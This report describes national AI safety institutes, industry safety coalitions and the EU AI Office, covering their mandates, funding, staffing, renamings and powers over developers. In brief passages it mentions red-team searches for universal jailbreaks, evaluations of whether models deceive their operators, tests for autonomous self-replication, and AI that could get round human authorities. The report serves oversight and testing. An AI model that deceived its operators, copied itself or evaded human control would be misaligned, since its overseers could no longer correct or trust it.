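# What National AI Safety Institutes and Industry Safety Coalitions Do

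## What these bodies are and where they came from

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI models. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments have since set up something similar. Over the same period, the companies that build the models formed their own coalition, the Frontier Model Forum, and signed a series of public safety pledges. With few exceptions, these bodies cannot order developers to do anything. They work by testing, publishing, advising and persuading, and people disagree about whether that is enough to change what developers and governments do.

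Both founding institutes have changed their names. The British one ("the UK institute") became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one ("the US centre") began as the US AI Safety Institute and has had two names since.

### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI's o1 was one in December 2024 but no longer is. The definition determines whose models get tested and which companies may join the Frontier Model Forum. When four companies launched the Forum, they counted only models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023). Read literally, that excludes every model already on the market. Under the looser test in the Forum's *Our mission*, a model qualifies if it beats all others that have been in wide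 deployment for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of dangerous capability. The Forum chose this wording so that several companies could qualify at once.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Capability evaluations measure what the model can do. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Behaviour evaluations measure what the model tends to do unprompted, such as whether it deceives its operator. Others test *safeguards*, the training, filters and account controls that stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

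Testers usually probe safeguards by *red teaming*, which the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) describes as simulating attacks or misuse to work out how to prevent them. One measure of a safeguard's strength is how long an expert takes to find a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that defeats all of a model's safety rules. Computer Weekly reported that this time rose from minutes to several hours for the UK institute's red teamers over a few generations of models.

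*Pre-deployment testing* is the evaluation of a model by an outside body before its public release. The AI Security Institute lists two early cases, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both tested jointly with the US centre in late 2024. Testing takes place before release so that the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back. This matters most for an *open-weight model*, such as one of Meta's Llama models, whose parameters (the "weights", the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and run. Once copies are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them or add a filter.

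### Four kinds of body

The organisations that do this work differ less in their methods than in who pays them and who can give them instructions.

A *government institute* runs on public money and answers to ministers. The forerunner of the UK's AI Security Institute was a taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its chair reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the department's Secretary of State, and its spending went through the department's accounts. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced on 22 July 2026 that responsibility for the institute would move from the department to the Cabinet Office, closer to the Prime Minister. By November 2026, the institute described itself as part of the Cabinet Office.

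An *industry coalition* belongs to its member companies. Member firms fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it. In June 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Whether the Forum is also a lobby has been in question since it opened. The Forum says it does not lobby, but Confino's (2023) Fortune report, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called it possibly the first true AI lobby and described its purpose as helping to craft regulation. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) trade association, a type of non-profit that American tax law allows to lobby, so its members could change its policy of not lobbying. Each member can also lobby on its own behalf.

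A *mixed public-private consortium* puts officials and companies in the same working groups. The main example is run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the US Department of Commerce that also houses the US centre. NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium on 2 November 2023 and brought in more than 280 organisations. Members include companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as well as non-profits and state and local governments, MeriTalk reported. NIST is publicly funded, and members contribute in kind, with expertise, products, data or models. Each member signs a research agreement with NIST, which must name everyone who takes part, even informally. NIST also sets the consortium's purpose. In May 2026 it dropped "Safety Institute" from the title and shifted the focus towards what it called "AI innovation and adoption". Existing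 members had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope.

*Private evaluators* operate outside both government and the developers. By September 2023, before any government institute existed, METR, a non-profit formerly known as ARC Evals, had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release. It looked for what it called autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability of a model to copy itself and keep going without human help. As of 2025, METR was funded by donations and answered to its own board, and it could test only what developers chose to show it.

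Some organisations are involved in several of these bodies. METR advised the British taskforce and joined the American consortium, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, welcomed the consortium's launch in a statement that NIST published. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft belong to both the consortium and the Forum. Involvement in these bodies is therefore a poor guide to an organisation's independence, which is better judged by who could cut off its money or access.

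### Why governments wanted testers of their own

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the British taskforce, the department that housed it employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. Only one was a frontier AI researcher, a doctoral student with three years' experience in the field who had paused his degree. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave these figures in its first progress report and added that eleven weeks later its team had more than 50 years of collective experience, which it called an order of magnitude increase in state capacity. Total years of experience are a crude measure of what a state can do. The starting figure is harder to dispute, and a department with one specialist cannot check what a company says about its own model.

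The other argument was for independence. The taskforce warned that without a neutral third party, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper that ministers presented to Parliament that November, said that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, to no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results.

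Universities or non-profits might have filled that gap, and a few were trying, but the government thought the state had to do some of the work itself, for two reasons. First, tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, an examiner has to know which pieces of information are hard to get, and governments do not share those. Second, ministers saw room for a go-between. Competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit what rival firms can tell each other about a danger, and developers had no clear way to tell the government either.

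Under its founding paper, the institute would not be a regulator or take responsibility for release decisions. It also would not certify any system as "safe", partly because evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a model can do. Ministers expected the institute to help governments and companies make better-informed decisions and to give early warning of the worst risks.

This was a strong argument for gaining knowledge, but it dealt much less with what would happen if a test found something alarming and the company released the model anyway. The institute also depended from the start on the firms it was meant to check. The taskforce reported that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised it "deep model access", but it had no guarantee beyond that promise.

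### From the 2023 pledges to the 2026 summit

The companies acted before the institutes existed. On 21 July 2023, seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing before release with the involvement of independent experts. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. Eight more companies joined the commitments on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

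The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. By the AI Safety Institute's count, 28 countries, including China, signed a joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). On the second day, a smaller group went further and recognised, in a statement, the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models (UK government, 2023). The statement lists ten governments, the European Union and the leading Western developers, but not China.

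Britain launched its institute the same day. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced it on 26 October. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary explained that the institute would turn the taskforce into a more permanent body (Donelan, 2023). The United States announced its own institute the same week. Japan followed in February 2024, and by then the British institute said it had begun testing models before their release.

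At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in an international network.

The mood changed in 2025. At the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, the American Vice President, JD Vance, put pro-growth AI policy ahead of safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement. Within days the UK institute had exchanged "Safety" for "Security" in its name. In June the US centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December the network took a new title built around measurement, evaluation and science. India hosted the next summit in 2026 under the name AI Impact Summit. (The US centre acquired its present name, which contains the words "Super Intelligence", that October.)

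The UK institute's testing changed less than its new name suggested. Observers took the name change as a sign that the institute would leave out topics such as algorithmic bias. That would be a change from its 2023 founding paper, which made bias and harm to democracy an evaluation priority. But the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) summarises two years of the institute's testing under cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence, and all five have a counterpart in the 2023 plans.

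### A first description, from 2024

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identified seven jurisdictions with a body of roughly this type. It grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" that had grown out of the Bletchley process. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and none could regulate. The EU's AI Office did similar work but fell outside the group because it also enforces a law.

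The study sorts the work of these institutes into three functions. *Research* was mostly practical, empirical work, such as the UK institute's exploration of "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Standards* included attempts to shape how others behave, for instance the US centre's draft guidance on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. *Cooperation* connected governments, companies and scientists through summits, bilateral agreements and shared scientific reports. Evaluation was part of all three functions, because tests produce research findings, can become standards if enough people adopt them, and give governments that use the same ones something definite to exchange.

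The scheme describes the institutes' intentions well, but Araujo and colleagues acknowledged that it rested on little evidence of what the institutes had actually done. By the autumn of 2024, only the UK institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. The American body had detailed plans, and the Japanese one had said it would do no research and development. No single institute fit the scheme neatly. Britain's founding paper lists evaluation, research and information exchange as core functions but does not list standards separately, and Britain left formal standard-setting to a hub that the Alan Turing Institute leads. The US centre put more emphasis on standards, as one would expect given that it sits inside a standards agency.

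Araujo and colleagues were mostly positive about the institutes' lack of regulatory power. They argued that it kept the institutes small, quick and clear of political fights, and that being part of the state still gave them some leverage, because a company that refused to cooperate might face firmer rules later. That leverage lasts only as long as companies believe the rules could come. The study also reports critics' objections that the institutes were too narrow, at risk of duplicating the work of existing standards bodies, and close enough to industry to put their impartiality in doubt.

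The study ended its August 2024 survey with a guess that a second wave of institutes might give innovation and the benefits of AI as much weight as safety, and it named France and India as places to watch. Those two countries hosted the next two summits. Less than a year after the study appeared, the British and American institutes, both part of the first wave, had dropped "safety" from their names.

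## Setting up an institute: mandate, legal powers, money and staff

Ministers set up the British and American institutes by announcement, without a statute, and later ministers have renamed them, moved them and replaced their leaders in much the same way. An institute created like this is quick to set up, but most of the founder's decisions remain open to revision: which department hosts the body, what it works on, what it can demand from companies, how much money it gets, whom it can hire and who gives it instructions. Britain and the United States made several of these decisions differently in 2023, and both governments had reopened some of them by the end of 2026.

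### The host department

Britain's institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of AI development surprised even them, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished in May 2026. He housed the work in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which he had set up that year (BCS, *All change in government departments for the tech sector*). The AI Security Institute describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government". A new department and the Prime Minister's personal backing made that easier than it would have been in an old ministry.

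On 21 July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and shared out its functions. Baroness Smith, the Leader of the House of Lords, said in a written statement to Parliament on his behalf that the changes, including the institute's transfer to the Cabinet Office, would take practical effect that day where possible, as Markson (2026) reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*. The UK government's press release of 24 July, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, placed the institute more specifically in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that joins 10 Downing Street to the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the Prime Minister and cabinet.

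The move also put the institute in the same office as an AI Taskforce, whose remit is to transform public services and raise growth. The Taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it. Narayan had dealt with the institute in a more junior post before Burnham gave him the country's first cabinet-level AI brief, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). The announcement did not place the institute under the Taskforce, but a minister responsible for spreading AI through the public sector has some reason to prefer reassuring test results.

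The founders of the American institute placed it in NIST, an old agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards. NIST does not police AI companies, so a developer can show it an unreleased model without handing evidence to an enforcer. A measurement agency can also give test results a scientific standing that a political office cannot. But this leaves the centre far from power, since it sits below the director of NIST, who sits below the Commerce Secretary. Its mandate also covers only unclassified evaluations, although its staff coordinate with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies.

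### The mandate and the changes of name

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained why the British institute changed its name in a written statement of 24 February 2025, titled "AI Security Institute". He said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. Other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge competition, would handle those issues. The word "always" is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which included bias, and Kyle's statement narrowed the remit, at least on paper.

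Kyle kept the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons and on cyber-attacks, and still allowed that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. In June 2026 the institute's list of research areas still included alignment (whether systems behave as their makers intend), control (how to oversee a system that does not) and the influence of AI on people's views. Kyle also added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and said the institute's concerns included crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He promised that the institute would test models from any country, open or closed.

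The security label brought the institute closer to agencies that hold secret knowledge. Kyle listed the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among the institute's partners, and its interim director as of June 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In a Lords exchange in March 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell complained that the government had "conspicuously rebranded" the institute and shifted its language from safety to growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He asked why, if ministers still cared about safety, they were so reluctant to put safety duties into an AI bill.

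The US government used harsher language when it first renamed its AI Safety Institute. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, published in June 2025, Lutnick complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged the body's primary role "more or less the same": it would still help to write voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks. The department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which leaves less room than the British remit does for dangers that nobody has yet observed.

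Other duties on the list have more to do with national rivalry. The centre must compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, and help to secure American dominance of international standards. These duties make it harder for the centre to claim neutrality as a measurement agency. When it assesses a Chinese model, as it did in 2026 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it is also under instructions to advance American interests. The assessment may still be accurate, but readers abroad have more reason to check the method.

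The American institute's second renaming, in 2026, changed almost nothing else. In late September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Researchers normally use that term for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. The order defined it, for the time being, as the same technologies that federal law already calls AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 list nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

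Both institutes survived a change of government. The British one has now served three Prime Ministers from two parties, and the American one survived even though Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, credited its survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. Tests for weapons and hacking are easy for either side to defend, whereas British ministers dropped the work on bias. A founder who wants an institute to last might reasonably start with national security risks, though this would leave out harms that many people already experience.

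### What the institutes can demand

Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model, answer a question or delay a release. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the government planned to give the British institute binding regulatory functions. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, made no commitment to do so in her reply, which is listed under the heading "AI Security Institute". She said existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Under that approach, a medical regulator would deal with a diagnostic tool and a financial regulator with a lending model. The approach works less well for a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses and may be dangerous before anyone uses it.

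Ministers present the institute as a source of knowledge for bodies that have legal powers. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a minister told a committee that it "complements the regulatory regimes" and often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator. But the institute's own lack of legal power limits what it knows, and therefore what it can tell regulators. Its researchers can study how a finished system behaves, but they have no right to information about how companies train their leading models and, according to the New York Times article, do not receive it.

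### The money

In June 2026, the British institute put its funding at £66 million per financial year. It also had priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion and could award over £15 million in research grants. Some press figures are larger. The New York Times reported £360 million in government backing, and *AI oversight*, an opinion piece in Mint, cited £240 million that the government gave in 2025. The opinion piece put the annual budget at about £66 million in the same sentence, so the £240 million presumably covers several years.

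In October 2026 the Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed the money as part of a package that the Chancellor, John Healey, was to include in his Budget. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. The Treasury did not specify how many years the £120 million would cover, although it gave a three-year period for a smaller award of £23 million to the AI Economics Institute. If spread over three years, the £120 million would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60 per cent, to £106 million. Over six years it would add £20 million a year.

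The American centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts that at about one-eighth of the British budget. One would expect the American budget to be the larger, since most of the companies whose models need testing are American. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request suggests that even the firms the centre examines consider its budget small, though a company may well want a competent federal tester if only because the alternative could be a different set of rules in every state.

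### Hiring people who could earn far more

An AI safety institute needs people whom AI companies also want to hire. In May 2026, staff at the British institute below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. That is high pay for a civil servant, but far less than the multimillion-dollar packages some of them had turned down. Several described the job as a "tour of duty", a few years of public service between better-paid posts. The institute had more than 100 technical staff in June 2026. Even if 100 of them earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the annual budget, leaving money for computing, grants and the policy and operations teams.

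In Washington, by contrast, the centre's whole allocation would pay about 51 people at $195,000 each, leaving nothing for other expenses. Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that recruiting for government is difficult and that hiring testing experts is harder still. He also spoke of "tours of duty" and said they required resources.

Recruiting from AI companies brings in knowledge that a government cannot easily develop itself, but also people with ties to those companies. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning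 of 2023, and by May 2026 it was on course for a valuation of perhaps $900 billion, so he gave up a large gain by selling. Selling shares removes the most obvious conflict of interest but does less about the prospect of returning to a company job, which is inherent in a tour of duty.

The American centre has had particular trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, the Associated Press reported. His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed that NIST director Arvind Raman would serve as acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The department gave no reason for Fall's departure and no date for a permanent appointment, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*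 (2026) noted. Raman was still running both NIST and the centre in early November.

### Who gives the instructions

On 12 October 2026 Reuters, citing the news site The Information, said the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If so, Fall shared management of the centre with two White House officials for most or all of his short term.

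Four weeks later the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer its specific questions. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement or different ones. The centre is still formally part of NIST.

Critics see a loss of independence and fear that political appointees could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry, even on subjects as serious as bioweapons. The administration has also given AI policy to the Director of National Intelligence and a senior Pentagon official. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, thinks this treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

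The other reading is that a small office three levels down in the Commerce Department had little influence to lose. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made. Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that it could bring prominence and perhaps money. Kratsios, one of the two men to whom the staff would report, had already told Congress that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", which is some evidence for their view.

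Both readings can be true, because someone who can get an evaluator a hearing can usually also tell it to be quiet. Britain moved its institute to the centre of government in the same year and drew less alarm, perhaps partly because it did so openly. Parliament received a written statement, and members know which office to question. Congress has no clear office to question when the reporting line is informal. It can summon the acting director, but someone else may be giving the instructions. The best evidence would be whether the American centre still publishes findings that embarrass an American company, but by August it had stopped publishing its test reports, for reasons that remain unclear.

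| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Technology department until July 2026, then the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Mandate | Serious AI risks with security implications, including crime and uncontrolled systems | Voluntary standards, national security testing, comparison with foreign systems |
| Power over developers | None | None |
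| Money | £66m a year (June 2026); a further £120m, period not given (October 2026) | $10m in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (June 2026) | "Tiny", in the Associated Press's description (November 2026) |
| Head | Adam Beaumont, interim director (June 2026) | Arvind Raman, acting director (November 2026) |
| Reporting line | To the centre of government, by a formal transfer | Formally to Commerce; informally to the White House, according to former officials (November 2026) |

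### Proposals for a legal footing

A statute could make an institute permanent, so that closing it would take another law, or give it powers over companies, or both. The American proposals are almost entirely about permanence.

Congress first tried to authorise what was then the AI Safety Institute in 2024, when committees in both chambers advanced bills. FedScoop described the House version, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, as the more "stripped down". Neither bill became law, and Obernolte introduced a new one, the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)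 reported. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

Obernolte called the funding in his own bill "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, roughly the British level, and another to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill's progress.

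The bill would not let the centre compel anyone. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* stresses voluntary collaboration and standards. *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, adds that the evaluations would be confidential and that the bill would shield what companies share from public disclosure and from use by regulators. These terms should make firms more willing to take part, but they would also make it harder for outsiders to learn what a test found. PolicyRisk still listed the bill as in committee in late August 2026. Obernolte has also put the same idea into a draft framework with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. That framework would override many state AI laws, which is far more contentious than setting up a small testing centre.

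In Britain the argument is more about powers, and it has produced less text. Keir Starmer's government promised an AI bill that never appeared. When peers asked about legislation on 16 July 2026, the minister cited the institute's work as part of the answer, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August, Narayan told Reuters he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if it proved necessary, ITPro's *Reports* says. In a speech on 12 October he went a little further and said the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

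The concrete part of that speech concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that ministers wanted to amend it to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

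The most far-reaching British proposal is a private member's bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 and the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Its definition of superintelligence, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), depends on whether a system could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round the human authorities. The bill would also have the state monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such systems, which would require people with the technical skill to recognise them. Parliament scheduled its second reading for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave it little chance of passing, because it lacked government backing and private members' bills rarely become law.

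## Other national designs, from research hubs to a regulator

The European Union already has the kind of legal powers that British and American lawmakers are still debating. Its AI Office can demand information from developers, test their models and have a model taken off the European market. Most other governments set up smaller bodies than the British institute. These bodies have similar names and mostly belong to the same international network, but some write guidance, some fund research, and others connect existing laboratories.

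| Institute | Host | Set up | Money or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | About 23 staff in an early count |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | May 2024, from a centre founded in June 2022 | S$10m a year |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 | 10–20bn won a year and at least 30 staff (2024 plan) |
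| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | November 2024 | C$50m over five years |
| France | Federation of existing state bodies | January 2025 | No figure published at its founding |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, with partner institutions | Announced January 2025 | Up to 200m rupees to start |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9m over four years |

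At recent exchange rates, none of these budgets comes to even a fifth of the British institute's £66 million a year.

### What the smaller institutes can do with a new model

Japan's institute is mainly a coordinator. It has a council, a steering committee and a secretariat of six teams, and it mainly produces guidance. When a new frontier model appears, the institute can advise Japanese companies on how to check the model for their own purposes. It is less well placed to find out what the model can do, since it said early on that it would do no research and development.

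Singapore and South Korea put their institutes inside research organisations, where staff have laboratories and work alongside engineers. They can test any model they can download or pay to use, but they need the developer's permission to test a closed model that is not yet on sale. Singapore gave the title of AI safety institute to its existing Digital Trust Centre, and Araujo and colleagues could not tell in 2024 whether the centre had really become similar to the British institute. They put the centre's set-up funding in 2022 at $37 million, which is about S$10 million a year over five years, so the new title may have brought little new money.

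Canada's institute works with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and largely funds research. Grants can build a field that barely exists, and funded scientists can pursue questions that government testers have no time for. But a grant takes months to produce a result, so this design does little for a minister who wants to know about a model that comes out next week.

The French and Indian institutes are federations. France created its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security on 31 January 2025, shortly before it hosted the Paris summit, and built it from bodies such as Inria, the state computer science institute, and the national testing laboratory. India chose a hub-and-spoke arrangement with its institutes of technology and other partners. After consulting companies including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in October 2024, the Indian government decided that the institute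 should set standards and identify risks but not regulate. It wants the work to use Indian datasets and reflect the country's languages and cultures, which could uncover faults in a new model that testers in London or California would miss. A federation gets skilled people cheaply, but they have other employers, and someone has to persuade them to set aside their other work when a new model needs testing.

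Australia's institute, the newest of the seven, is part of a government department. Its general manager, Kate Conroy, also leads work on responsible AI in the Royal Australian Air Force. The institute's budget averages about A$7.5 million a year. That could pay for a small team to follow other countries' tests and advise Australian ministers on them, but it would not pay for repeating many of those tests.

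### China's association

China is not a member of the international network. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues found a "Chinese AI Safety Network" with little apparent government involvement and no website in Chinese. They could not establish whether the projects on its English website had any input from the network or were work its members would have done anyway.

In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and policy institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and presented it as China's counterpart to the safety institutes abroad. It gives foreign governments a point of contact, but any testing depends on the members' own laboratories. The association can bring together experts to examine a new Chinese model, but its status as a counterpart to those institutes does not give them the right to see the model before release.

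Another Chinese body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, helped to write the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Zeng Yi led jointly with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent were among the contributors. The report uses public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of frontier AI. Most had made good progress in setting up institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying what companies do. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

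The study bases its risk analysis on evaluations that others had already done, and it disclaims any official position. It is therefore poor evidence of how much testing the Chinese government does. However, its finding about the 24 countries fits the pattern among the smaller institutes, which are easier to found than to equip to test a frontier model.

### Kenya and the case for an African institute

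Kenya agreed to join the international network in 2024 as its only African member, but did not say at the time what its institute would look like. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute or office on the continent. Only 26.8 per cent of the African states they had data for showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

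Segun and colleagues argue for an African institute because the continent faces different risks, which the people who write the rules elsewhere tend to overlook. They point to altered audio clips that spread during Kenya's 2022 election and to deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech during the Tigray war in Ethiopia. Another strong example is from Ghana, where somebody used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence the presidential election. Ghana had to rely on an American company, OpenAI, to notice the attempt, document it and ban the accounts. Segun and colleagues also want tests in more than 25 African languages and an early warning system.

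An African institute could look for this kind of misuse and test released models in languages that developers neglect. It would be much less likely to get access to models before release, because the leading developers are based elsewhere and have little to lose by refusing. A continental institute might have more influence than a national one, but African states would have to agree on who funds and directs it. Segun and colleagues also propose an annual safety forum at the African Union.

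### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's technology department and was set up in 2024 with €46.5 million in funding. It does some of the same work as the institutes. In July 2025, it was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise on AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves), according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But it also enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, against companies that provide general-purpose models.

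The Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. These providers must deal with large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Releasing a model's weights openly does not exempt the provider from these duties. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

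This left the Commission asking companies for voluntary access to their models in May 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet led to access to its Mythos model. The British institute, which has no legal powers, had already tested Mythos.

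### How the AI Office would get to test a model

A developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office should therefore hear about a model before the public does. It can then send the developer a formal request for information, with a deadline and a warning that incomplete or misleading answers may lead to a fine.

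The European Commission's *Article 92*, which reproduces the law, lets the Office test the model if the company's answers were not enough to judge whether it is obeying the Act, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Before testing, the Office must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

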